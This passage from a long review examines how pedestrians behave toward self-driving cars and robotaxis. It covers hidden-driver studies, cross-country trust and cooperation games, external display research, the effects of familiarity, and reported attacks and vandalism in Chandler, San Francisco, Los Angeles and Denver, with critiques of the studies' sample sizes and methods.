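In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, Li, Currano and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands and compared the results with the American and Mexican ones. They report that the pedestrians in the Netherlands changed their behaviour when the car seemed to have no driver.

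People in groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than people on their own did, but looked at an ordinary car for less time. Companions probably distract each other from an ordinary car and point out a strange one, as some people in Sydney did. This complicates comparisons between countries, because if researchers film friends on a day out in one city and commuters in another, people in the first city will seem more curious about driverless cars even if individuals in the two cities are no different.

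The samples are also small for this purpose. Suppose that about half of people cross in front of the car in each place. With the numbers in the Mexican study and the same 80 per cent power as in earlier calculations, the smallest difference that researchers could reliably detect is:

(1.960 + 0.842) × √(0.25/113 + 0.25/81) ≈ 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

Comparing the 67 people Rothenbücher and colleagues filmed at Stanford with the 130 people studied in the Netherlands gives a similar figure, 21 points. So pedestrians in two countries could differ considerably without the studies detecting it.

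### Who believed the car was driving itself?

Hidden-driver studies depend on people believing that the car is driving itself, and it is hard to compare this belief between countries. At Stanford, 87 per cent of interviewees believed it. In the Nottingham study of a smiling car, only 52 per cent of respondents did, and nearly a third weren't sure. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Ghost driver reveals what visual cues from autonomous cars* reports that more than 80 per cent of the Nottingham respondents believed it, which fits only if we add the people who weren't sure. British pedestrians look either much more sceptical than Americans or about the same, depending on how we count the unsure respondents.

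Li and colleagues also showed videos of a hidden-driver car to 101 people online. A smaller share of them believed the car was driving itself than of pedestrians who had met it in the street. The researchers tested whether the car's characteristics and the viewers' feelings were linked to this belief, but the only significant predictor was whether a viewer had noticed that no driver was visible. This makes it less likely that people in hidden-driver studies rely mainly on stickers and sensors, although a sample of 101 could easily miss a weaker influence.

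The result is another reason to be careful when comparing countries. Reflections can stop people from seeing into a car, so more people could believe the same car is driverless in one city than in another simply because of the weather. Comparing only the people who noticed the empty seat may not fix this, since they may have looked harder because they were already more wary.

### A money game in Japan and the United States

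Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, studied whether people take advantage of machines that cooperate with them. In 2021, 600 people in Japan played a game online for small amounts of money, either with another person or with an AI. The researchers compared them with 604 people in the United States who had played the same games in an earlier study. Each person played once.

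About two-thirds of them played the Trust game. The first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or can trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and a selfish split of 100 points for themselves and none for the first player.

The others played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. If one player cooperates, the other can earn more by being selfish, but two selfish players earn less than two cooperative ones. In both games, the researchers set the AI to cooperate as often as human players in the same role had.

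| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% | −10 points |
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% | −41 points |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% | +1 point |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% | −13 points |

Second players in the Trust game give the clearest evidence of exploitation, because they already know the other player has trusted them. In the United States, 66 per cent of them exploited an AI and 25 per cent exploited a person. In Japan, the figures were 44 and 34 per cent.

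Players then rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited an AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a person (1.5), whereas Japanese players felt about equally guilty either way. Japanese players who had exploited an AI still rated their happiness at 5.1.

Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may exploit AI less because they would feel bad about it, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. These ratings also leave out anyone who felt too guilty to exploit the AI. The researchers' other possible explanations are that Japanese people care more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or are more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's success.

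The paper's abstract describes this kind of exploitation as absent in Japan, but the data don't support so strong a claim. Second players there cooperated less with the AI than with people, though the difference was not significant. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent interval from 6 points more cooperation with the AI to 26 points less. The researchers estimate that they had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed.

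There is better evidence that the two countries differ. In the Trust game, the gap between human and AI partners was 31 points larger in the United States (p = 0.006), but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it did not differ significantly.

### Does the game predict what people do in the street?

A pedestrian who sees a robotaxi slowing down is in a similar position to the second player, and can either let it go first or walk out and make it stop. But at a zebra crossing the pedestrian has priority, so walking out isn't exploitation. The stakes are also much higher for a pedestrian, who can die by misjudging a car, while the Japanese players were competing for a bonus of at most ¥200, or about two dollars.

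In the game, nobody received the AI's winnings, but a robotaxi may have a passenger who is in a hurry. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer if another person would get its earnings. Americans may therefore treat an occupied robotaxi better than the game suggests. Robotaxis often drive without a passenger, so researchers could check whether pedestrians give way more often when they can see someone inside.

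The game also measures selfishness rather than hostility. The players earned money by exploiting the AI, whereas someone who kicks a robotaxi makes no money from it. A person could readily make a robotaxi wait without ever wanting to damage it.

Karpus and colleagues leave open whether their results hold outside the laboratory. If they do, the researchers expect driverless taxis to catch on in Tokyo before New York. Which city adopts them first wouldn't be a good test of the theory, because regulators and companies also influence where robotaxis operate. A better test would be to choose crossings in Japan and the United States and count how often pedestrians at each one walk out in front of robotaxis and ordinary taxis.

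The Japanese result may not apply across Asia. The same paper mentions research in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle than a human-driven one.

### External displays in different countries

Studies of external displays allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can show people in several countries the same vehicle. Researchers used a BMW virtual-reality simulator to test 82 people across Mannheim in Germany, Mountain View in California and Shanghai. A self-driving car with a pulsing band of light, a screen with icons, or no display approached at 40 km/h and either gave way or drove past. Participants pressed a button when they thought they knew what the car would do, then stated their prediction.

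When the car yielded, the band of light raised the share of correct answers from 64 to 86 per cent in Germany and from 59 to 87 per cent in the United States. In China, neither display significantly affected accuracy, although people answered sooner with one.

Displays made people worse at recognising that the car was going to drive past. The share of correct answers fell from 97 to 83 per cent with the band of light in Germany, and from 93 to 69 per cent with the icons in the United States. In China, it fell from 97 per cent to 82 per cent with the light and 80 per cent with the icons, though neither drop was significant on its own. A car travelling at 40 km/h is already a clear warning, so a light that people don't understand can only confuse them.

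The experimenters analysed each country separately and did not test whether the effect of the displays differed between them, so the results do not show that displays help Germans and Americans but not Chinese people. The Chinese group was also the smallest, with about 22 people, so a real improvement was more likely to go undetected there. In addition, only the American version had a traffic guard at the zebra crossing.

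The interviews do suggest a real difference. Chinese participants associated the slow pulsing with a warning or thought it was decoration. Earlier research had found that drivers in China seldom stopped for pedestrians, so people there may not have expected the car to give way, whatever it displayed.

Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, describe two online video studies with German and Chinese participants. In one, a symbol of a walking person influenced trust and willingness to cross in both countries. In the other, polite messages from an automated delivery vehicle increased trust and acceptance in both countries, and made Chinese participants more likely to comply.

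Colley and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 28 people from Germany and the United States. A pulsing light strip on the bumper had similar benefits in both countries. The Americans tended to take more risks when crossing and found the task less mentally demanding. With so few participants, a handful of bold Americans could have produced the difference in risk-taking.

*Teaching Cars How to Speak Human* (Wesseling, 2025) reports a much larger survey of 251 people in China, 239 in Germany and 220 in the United States. Participants watched videos of seven ways a self-driving car could communicate, including a screen on the front, sound, and smartphone messages, and said which they preferred. On a scale from 1 to 7, Chinese participants rated the usability of these methods at 5.4 on average, Americans at 4.3 and Germans at 3.5.

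Chinese participants may have liked the technology more, or they may just have given higher ratings to everything. Comparing how people in each country ranked the seven methods avoids this problem. The screen ranked first for usability in all three countries, followed by lights in the road surface and augmented reality, which adds information to a person's view of the street. In dangerous situations, though, only Germans and Americans clearly preferred the screen. Chinese participants thought lights in the road, augmented reality and sound would work about as well as the screen.

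In all three countries, between 58 and 63 per cent of people also wanted the car to state what it was doing ("I brake") instead of advising others ("You can cross").

In a virtual-reality study that followed, Wesseling found that symbols worked best in Germany, while both symbols and human-like displays suited participants in China. A friendly face on a car may therefore be better received in some countries than in others. Symbols seem the safer choice for a vehicle meant for sale worldwide.

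### When unfamiliarity looks like culture

In the Netherlands, some people told the hidden-driver researchers that they were afraid of driverless cars. "We were trying to run away from it," one said. According to The Drive, they were afraid partly because they didn't know how the cars work. If so, unfamiliarity contributed to their fear, and people in other countries might react the same way.

Differences in familiarity could distort a comparison between countries. Suppose that in every country, 40 per cent of people who are new to driverless cars hesitate when they meet one, compared with 10 per cent of people who are used to them. Then 16 per cent of pedestrians will hesitate in a city where 80 per cent are used to the cars, and 37 per cent will in a city where only 10 per cent are. Researchers who didn't ask about experience could easily conclude that people in the second city had a more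 cautious culture.

Pittsburgh offers some evidence on familiarity because companies were testing self-driving cars on its streets years before robotaxis became common. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) analyses a survey of pedestrians and cyclists that the city's transport department carried out in 2021. Respondents rated the safety of self-driving vehicles from 1 to 5. The table combines the separate results for people with and without a car.

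| Familiarity with the technology | Respondents | Average safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely familiar | 162 | 4.0 |
| Mostly familiar | 254 | 3.9 |
| Somewhat familiar | 303 | 3.5 |
| Not familiar at all | 68 | 2.8 |

Bedekar infers that educating people about the technology would increase their confidence in it. That could be true, but people who already like self-driving cars are also more likely to read about them. Age may also contribute, since the average rating was 4.1 among respondents under 25 and 3.5 among those aged 55 to 64. The paper reports a sample of over 1,200 people, but its tables of safety ratings cover only 787.

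Knowing how self-driving vehicles work is different from encountering them in daily life, and a person can have either kind of familiarity without the other. Someone who passes dozens of robotaxis a day, for example, may have no idea how they work.

To measure how living with robotaxis changes opinion, researchers could poll the same residents before the vehicles arrive and again a year later, and do the same in a similar city that doesn't get them. Any change that occurred in both cities, for instance after news of a crash, would not count as an effect of living with the vehicles. Comparing opinion in cities with and without robotaxis would not isolate this effect, because companies may choose cities where residents and officials already welcome them.

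### Twenty minutes among robotaxis

Chang, Yi and colleagues, in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, measured people's trust before and after they encountered robotaxis. In an area of China where robotaxis operate commercially, 33 people spent 20 minutes walking back and forth over a zebra crossing without traffic lights. Robotaxis passed at random among buses, trucks and ordinary cars, and the robotaxi company Pony.ai also provided a car that drove past repeatedly. Roof lights showed that the robotaxis were driving themselves.

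Participants trusted self-driving vehicles more after the session than before it. The researchers think this was because the vehicles consistently slowed or stopped for them. This explanation is sensible, but without a comparison group, the study can't rule out others. People might also have given higher ratings the second time because they had got used to the crossing or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The Pony.ai car had a safety driver in the front seat, although the researchers had described it as fully unmanned, so some participants may have felt reassured that a person could step in.

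Trust increased more among people who were more confident about crossing in front of self-driving vehicles. Each additional point on the confidence scale was associated with 0.69 more points of trust before the session and 0.82 more afterwards. Chang and colleagues suggest that good experiences strengthened the impressions people arrived with. But participants answered the confidence questions only after the session, so a good experience could have made them both more confident and more trusting.

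People who admitted to more mistakes, such as crossing without checking the traffic, trusted self-driving vehicles slightly more, as did people who were less inclined to give way. Chang and colleagues point out that the vehicles always responded safely, so careless people may have learned that their mistakes had no consequences. If they expect the same from human-driven cars on the same road, familiarity with self-driving vehicles could put them in danger.

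Trust in vehicles with a light strip also grew with repetition in experiments by Colley and colleagues, whose participants took part on three days within a week. After repeated encounters, people understood the vehicles better, felt safer and found crossing less demanding. The experiments included a virtual-reality study with 24 people in Germany.

Studies that expose people to the vehicles for twenty minutes or three sessions can show how they get over their first uncertainty, but not how they feel after a year. Nobody in these studies encountered the vehicles as a regular part of daily life, and the vehicles in the street experiment made no serious mistakes. Familiarity doesn't guarantee acceptance, since some people who have joined local campaigns against robotaxis live in cities where the vehicles are common.

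### What would a fair comparison look like?

Researchers comparing countries have to allow for how people in each one already cross the road. Colley and colleagues describe observations of pedestrians at traffic lights in Nagoya, Japan, and Strasbourg, France. The French took more risks, and other people's behaviour influenced them more. Researchers who tested a driverless car in both cities would probably see the same difference and might wrongly attribute it to attitudes to automation.

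They could avoid this mistake by using an ordinary car in both cities as well, and comparing how much people's behaviour changes:

difference between countries = (self-driving − ordinary, country A) − (self-driving − ordinary, country B)

Karpus and colleagues' study works this way, with human players in place of ordinary cars. For second players in the Trust game, the calculation is (34 − 75) − (56 − 66) = −31 points.

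The drawback is that this approach needs many more people. Suppose that researchers want to detect a difference of 10 points and that about half of pedestrians cross in each of the four conditions. The number needed in each condition is:

*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 4 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 785

That makes about 3,140 people in total. The hidden-driver studies at Stanford, in Mexico and in the Netherlands observed 391 pedestrians between them.

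Studies comparing countries should also use the same vehicle, moving in the same way. The Stanford and Nottingham cars looked quite different, so if British and American pedestrians had reacted differently, we couldn't have told whether the people or the cars were responsible. Studies should also compare similar groups of people. Comparing a Californian campus with the streets of Mexico City partly means comparing students with the general public, so researchers should compare campuses with campuses and city centres with city centres.

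To allow for familiarity, researchers could ask people how often they have met a self-driving vehicle, then compare people with similar experience across the two countries. This works only if both countries have enough people at each level of experience. If nearly everyone in one city sees robotaxis daily and nobody in the other city has ever seen one, researchers can't separate experience from culture, however many people they interview.

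*Cross-Cultural Behavior Analysis of Street-Crossing Pedestrians in Japan and Germany* (Sprenger, Hell and colleagues, 2023) notes that direct comparisons between countries are scarce and difficult to carry out on real streets. Virtual reality removes some of this difficulty. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024), which uses the 2023 study's data, explains that headsets keep the surroundings the same in both countries. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) likewise used the same simulated crossing in Spain and Australia, with a self-driving vehicle approaching and other pedestrians nearby.

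But the same street won't be equally familiar to people in both countries. Traffic keeps left in Japan and Australia and right in Germany and Spain, so one group might have to look for the car in the opposite direction from usual. Researchers may need to mirror the scene, or change the signs and road markings as Wesseling did, to make the task equally natural for everyone. They would still have to recruit people with similar experience of self-driving vehicles, because a short session in a headset can't replace months of encountering robotaxis on the street.

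## Why do some people obstruct or attack self-driving vehicles?

People obstruct self-driving vehicles because they are curious, because they know the vehicles will stop, or because they are angry about the technology or the companies behind it. We don't know the motives for many of the most destructive attacks. Having a person on board doesn't reliably prevent hostility, since every van attacked in Chandler, Arizona, was carrying a safety operator. People have also attacked small, friendly-looking robots.

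### From games to damage

In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) describe ten cases of people interfering with cars that looked driverless but had a hidden driver. The cases ranged from playful to aggressive and came from five studies in three countries over four years. Each car had a fake lidar and the words "Driverless Vehicle" on its body, and pedestrians generally believed it was driving itself.

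The researchers call this behaviour "griefing", a term from online gaming for harassing other players by using a game's rules or physics in ways its makers didn't intend. They avoided "bullying" because some of the people in their studies didn't mean to be violent or demeaning. The term fits people who keep stepping in front of a car to make it brake, since they are exploiting a safety feature, but it fits rock-throwers less well because a rock would damage any car.

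Playful obstruction still counts as hostility in the sense used here. Moore and colleagues point out that any delay to a journey can be a problem for the company and its passengers, whatever the person in the road intended.

Such behaviour seems to have been uncommon. The Stanford, Mexican and Dutch studies described earlier observed 391 pedestrians in total. If these three studies are among the five, as seems likely, there was at most about one case for every 39 pedestrians.

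### Attacks in Chandler

Waymo began testing its vans in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler in 2017. By the start of 2019, police had recorded at least 21 attacks, according to KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019). People threw rocks, slashed a tyre, threatened staff and forced vans off the road. Phoenix New Times reported that one man pointed a gun at a van and its safety operator, and later received a year of supervised probation.

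One person can have several motives for obstructing self-driving vehicles, including fear, resentment and fun. A couple interviewed for Arkansas Online's *Driverless vehicles meet with animosity* said the trouble began when a self-driving van nearly hit their ten-year-old son as he played in a cul-de-sac. The husband didn't want to become the company's "real-world mistake", and the wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in a test. She also said her husband found it "entertaining" to brake hard in front of the vans.

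The man with the gun told police that he despised driverless cars, and mentioned that a self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian in nearby Tempe in March 2018. That death can't explain all the hostility, because some attacks happened before it. Ryan Randazzo, the *Arizona Republic* reporter who investigated the attacks, said in KGOU's *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019) that almost none followed a driving mistake by a van. He attributed them to a more general unease about companies testing this technology where people live.

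In another case, a drunk man stood in front of a van because he was "sick and tired" of seeing the vans in his neighbourhood. He got a warning. The safety operator didn't press charges and told police that the company preferred to stop sending vans to the area, so the obstruction seems to have worked.

Several of the attackers were drivers rather than pedestrians. The husband's Jeep alone forced vans off the road at least six times, according to Randazzo. The Chandler figures therefore cover hostility from the public in general, and we can't use them to work out how often pedestrians were hostile.

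### Attacks on robotaxis

Since then, people have attacked robotaxis in several American cities. *REVIVE* (2026), a paper on detecting vandalism and helping vehicles recover from it, cites news reports of the two 2024 attacks in the table below. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reports the San Francisco cases from 2025 and 2026, and MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports the Hollywood case.

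| Place | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | February 2024 | A crowd destroyed a robotaxi |
| San Francisco | September 2024 | A group sprayed graffiti on robotaxis with passengers inside |
| Los Angeles | June 2025 | People set robotaxis on fire during protests |
| San Francisco | Summer 2025 | Police arrested a man over four alleged incidents of vandalism |
| San Francisco | May 2026 | Two people smashed the windscreen of a robotaxi with a passenger inside |
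| Los Angeles | July 2026 | A man climbed onto a robotaxi in East Hollywood and damaged it |
| Denver | From September 2026 | Someone repeatedly blocked robotaxis and threw eggs at them |

The Denver attacks began the month Waymo launched its service there. The company counts at least 30. Its investigator reported seven to the police, who believe one man was responsible for all of them, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Stumpf writes in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police link him to about 30. The police have not identified him. Prosecutors declined to bring charges because they saw no damage, but are still collecting evidence. Waymo says it had to take the cars out of service and spend about $2,000 on cleaning.

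Nobody knows why one man drives around trapping Waymos with traffic cones. His car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to Lyft drivers, so Tangermann (2026) suggests in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that he may resent the competition. That is a reasonable guess, but the leased car is weak evidence of his motive.

### Curiosity and play

The evidence that some people obstruct self-driving vehicles out of curiosity comes mostly from watching how people behave. The playful pedestrians in Mexico City and the few people who tested the shuttles in La Rochelle and Trikala seemed to want to see the vehicle react and had no obvious wish to harm it.

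Children treat robots in the same way. *Walking with Robots* (2026) mentions early observations of children blocking robots in public once they discovered they could play with the sensors. Nomura, Kanda and colleagues asked children who had abused a robot in a Japanese shopping mall why they did it. Most were curious about how it would react or simply enjoyed abusing it. This is some of the most direct evidence about motives, because the researchers questioned the children soon after the event. However, five-to-nine-year-olds may not be a good guide to adults.

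If curiosity were the main motive, hostility should fade as the vehicles become familiar. Moore and colleagues say it is unclear how long this would take. Some visitors and children will also always be encountering a robotaxi for the first time.

### Taking advantage of a car that always stops

People may also obstruct a self-driving vehicle so that they can cross without waiting. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares a pedestrian and a car at a crossing to two drivers speeding towards each other, where the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way, even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car has no drunk or distracted driver, so the pedestrian can safely refuse to give way.

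Suppose that crossing now instead of waiting is worth 1 to a pedestrian, and that a collision would cost them 1,000. If *p* is the chance that the car yields, stepping out is worthwhile on average when:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1,000 > 0, or *p* > 1,000/1,001 ≈ 99.9 per cent.

A driver who yields 99.8 per cent of the time may seem reliable, but falls short of this threshold. A self-driving car that yields 99.99 per cent of the time passes it. If a fifth of the cars on a street drive themselves and the pedestrian can't tell which, the chance of yielding is the weighted average of the two:

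| Approaching car | Chance that it yields | Average gain from stepping out |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 99.8% | −1.00 |
| Unknown, one in five self-driving | 99.84% | −0.62 |
| Self-driving | 99.99% | +0.90 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a small difference in reliability could change behaviour a great deal. They also show why Volvo wanted to leave its cars unmarked, since pedestrians can't exploit a self-driving car they don't recognise.

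Millard-Ball's argument has limits. It assumes that the pedestrian leaves the car enough room to stop. The pedestrian's decision also depends on how likely they think the car is to stop, so someone who overestimates that chance will step out when they shouldn't. Many people don't trust self-driving cars nearly enough to take the risk. In several of the experiments described earlier, participants waited for the car to stop completely, even when they had priority.

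Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, used an online game to test whether people exploit a cautious car. Each participant drove a car towards a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other side. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took, so they could earn more by pushing onto the bridge out of turn and making the other car reverse.

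About 85 per cent of the 55 participants did this at least once. The 18 people in the control group played against a car that always backed off, and those who discovered this tended to exploit it at every opportunity. The control group knew they were taking advantage of the car, since only 32 per cent called their own driving fair, while 91 per cent said the car's was.

The game probably exaggerates what people would do on a street, because the researchers paid participants to be quick, nobody could get hurt, and the participants were drivers. The game also had no human opponents, so it can't show whether people push in because the other player is a machine. Karpus and colleagues compared human and machine players in their money games and found that Americans exploited a machine more readily than a person.

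Some men have used a robotaxi's caution to harass its passenger. The Autopian describes how a man stood in front of a car at a red light so that it wouldn't move and asked the woman inside for her phone number.

Millard-Ball's argument doesn't explain vandalism, because a pedestrian in a hurry gains nothing by smashing a windscreen. A car that stops for anyone gives vandals an opportunity, but they must have some other reason for wanting to damage it.

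### Anger over safety, disruption and jobs

One place to look for these reasons is in what people say when they object to robotaxis. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 public comments from San Francisco to the state regulator that was deciding whether robotaxis could charge for rides. The comments contained 2,283 sentences, and a computer program counted how many mentioned each complaint. These are some of the results:

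| Complaint | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Danger and conflicts with other road users | 76 |
| No eye contact or other communication | 76 |
| Congestion and blocked streets | 52 |
| Poor access for disabled people | 51 |
| Cameras and privacy | 42 |
| Too little public say in the decision | 25 |
| Lost jobs | 19 |
| Illegal driving | 0 |

The zero for illegal driving can't be right, because Nordhoff quotes residents who complained about cars running a red light and a stop sign. The program counted a sentence only if it contained at least two words or phrases from a list for that complaint, so it missed many complaints. Some lists also had more common words than others. "Pedestrian", "senior" and "cross" were on the list for communication, so a sentence could count towards that complaint without mentioning communication. The counts show which subjects came up, but their order isn't reliable.

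The comments show that people had specific grievances, and later events have added to them. During the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes and blocked key streets, according to a letter from the mayor that Barmann quotes. They had also caused gridlock during a power cut the previous December. But no report of an attack in the city shows that the attacker was angry about being held up. People who write to a regulator have also chosen a peaceful way to complain, so they may have little in common with vandals.

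Evidence that attackers are angry about jobs is weaker still. In the reports from Chandler, mostly commentators raised the subject. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told the reporters that people were "lashing out justifiably", and compared driverless cars to workers who replace strikers. The attackers quoted in the reports talked about safety, consent and their neighbourhood. The clearest example dates from 1829, when millworkers who had lost their jobs attacked a steam carriage on its way from London to Bath and injured its stoker, according to The Autopian's *Waymo incident that trapped harassed passengers in car*.

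Nordhoff argues that researchers should treat resistance as a response to legitimate concerns, not as a fault to correct. That view is fair to the Chandler parents who feared for their son, and to residents who resent being part of a test. But Nordhoff's theory also holds that people resist only when they feel threatened, which doesn't fit those who step in front of a car for fun.

### Wider protest

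People may sometimes target a self-driving vehicle because of what it represents. The protesters in Los Angeles in 2025 were demonstrating against immigration raids, in which robotaxis had no direct part. People may have seen the cars as symbols of powerful companies or of surveillance, since their cameras record what happens around them. Privacy was also a common theme in the San Francisco comments, and Rushkoff described a growing feeling that the companies developing the technology don't have the public's interests at heart.

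But a robotaxi is also easy to attack, because it stops when people surround it and often has nobody inside. To tell whether the crowd chose robotaxis as symbols or as easy targets, we would need to know whether people passed over ordinary cars that were just as easy to reach. If they burned whatever was nearby, we can learn little from the fires about attitudes to self-driving vehicles.

### Does a driver or a friendly look prevent attacks?

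Chandler is the best test of whether a person on board keeps people polite. People there attacked the vans even though all of them had backup drivers, as Stern confirms in *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle*. Some attackers must have seen the drivers, because one threatened an operator with a length of pipe. The steam carriage also had a crew.

The Chandler reports show only that a visible driver isn't enough to explain why nobody was hostile in Sydney. Stern expects people to behave worse around empty vehicles, and he could be right, but the reports don't allow a comparison with empty vans.

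Passengers don't seem to deter attackers either. The man in the San Francisco robotaxi in May 2026 spent about ten minutes inside while two people attacked it. He couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. During the six-minute attack that The Autopian describes, a crowd gathered in support of the attacker. A driver could have driven away in either case, which may be the main protection a driver offers.

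The best evidence on how small size and friendly looks affect attacks comes from robots. Strangers helped HitchBOT, a child-sized hitchhiking robot with a smiling face made of lights, across Canada in 2014, but vandals destroyed it in Philadelphia the following year. People have also kicked small delivery robots on pavements, and the children in the Japanese mall punched and kicked a robot that most of them considered humanlike.

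A respectful setting doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a talking robot with a female-sounding voice in a cathedral. When the robot ended a conversation because visitors kept straying off the subject, one of them called it a sexist name. The paper suggests that people may not extend the respect they show in a church to a robot.

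These cases show that friendly machines can provoke hostility, but they don't show that friendliness has no effect. A great many people treated HitchBOT kindly before one bad encounter destroyed it. A small robot is also easier to damage than a car and much less likely to hurt anyone, so people may be rougher with it than they would be with a vehicle.

### Why incident counts can mislead

We can't tell from a number of attacks whether hostility is common unless we know how much the vehicles were driving. By the end of 2018, Waymo's vans were covering more than 25,000 miles a day in Arizona. If they had driven 25,000 miles every day for two years, the Chandler attacks would work out at:

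(730 × 25,000) / 21 ≈ 870,000 miles per attack.

The true rate was probably higher, because the vans may well have driven less in the early months and people also attacked them in Tempe. CarAdvice's *Arizonans attack self-driving Waymo vans at least 21 times* reports that safety operators usually called a company dispatcher first and went to the police only in more extreme cases.

Waymo now drives about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf. That is roughly 23 times as much as the Arizona vans did. If attacks per mile had stayed the same, attacks would have risen from 10 or 11 a year to about 240 without people becoming more hostile.

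Distance driven is a crude measure of exposure to pedestrians, because a robotaxi passes far more people in a mile of central San Francisco than in a mile of suburb. Counting encounters, as Hulse did in Greenwich, would be better. Researchers would also need figures for ordinary cars and taxis, which people block and vandalise too. Attacks on ordinary vehicles may attract less attention, and most of these vehicles don't film them from every side.

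The number of incidents can also be much larger than the number of people responsible. One man may have carried out all 30 attacks in Denver, and the San Francisco suspect faced charges over four incidents. If police counted each of the Jeep's six encounters separately, its driver was responsible for more than a quarter of the Chandler total.

Incidents are a poor guide to public opinion. One person can carry out many attacks in a city where most people like robotaxis, and thousands of people who dislike them may never touch one. In Chandler, some residents called the police simply because the vans bothered them, while Waymo described Arizonans as "welcoming and excited". A survey of randomly chosen residents could show how many people share each view.

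### What could companies and cities do?

Moore and colleagues argue that companies should design self-driving vehicles with griefing in mind. They call their design principles "speculative" and offer them to start a discussion. Others have proposed more specific responses, but each has a drawback.

In a game run by Cooper and colleagues, 37 people faced a car that retaliated for one round after anyone pushed in. It took the bridge first and held the participant up for about 18 seconds, cutting that round's earnings to 2 cents at most. It also sounded its horn to signal the retaliation. Most of those who had pushed in stopped after a few rounds, whereas those in the control group went on for much longer.

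The method worked in the game partly because the same person met the same car 20 times. On a street, the car might punish someone other than the pedestrian who blocked it. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the punishment from that of the horn. A car programmed to get in people's way could make them angrier, particularly those who already feel they weren't consulted before it was put on their street.

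A gentler approach is for the car to work out what a person intends. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) predicted that people would step in front of empty cars to interrupt them, as they had done with robots in malls, and suggested that cars could respond better if they recognised this. But someone standing in the road to obstruct a car may look much like someone who is lost, ill or waiting for a friend. The car has to stop for all of them, so recognising hostility would mainly help it call for assistance or choose another route sooner.

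*How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians?* cites the Chandler attacks as a reason for cars to express emotions, saying that people there felt uncomfortable or scared. A friendlier car might reassure someone who is afraid of it, but seems much less likely to satisfy someone who objects to the company or its cameras.

Cities could also change the streets. If pedestrians do start to step out in front of cars at will, planners could put up fences, remove crossings and enforce the rules against jaywalking more strictly. This would protect traffic speeds by making walking harder, which could add to the resentment. Alternatively, as Millard-Ball suggests, planners could accommodate pedestrians by giving them more streets and having cars drop people off at the edge of busy districts.
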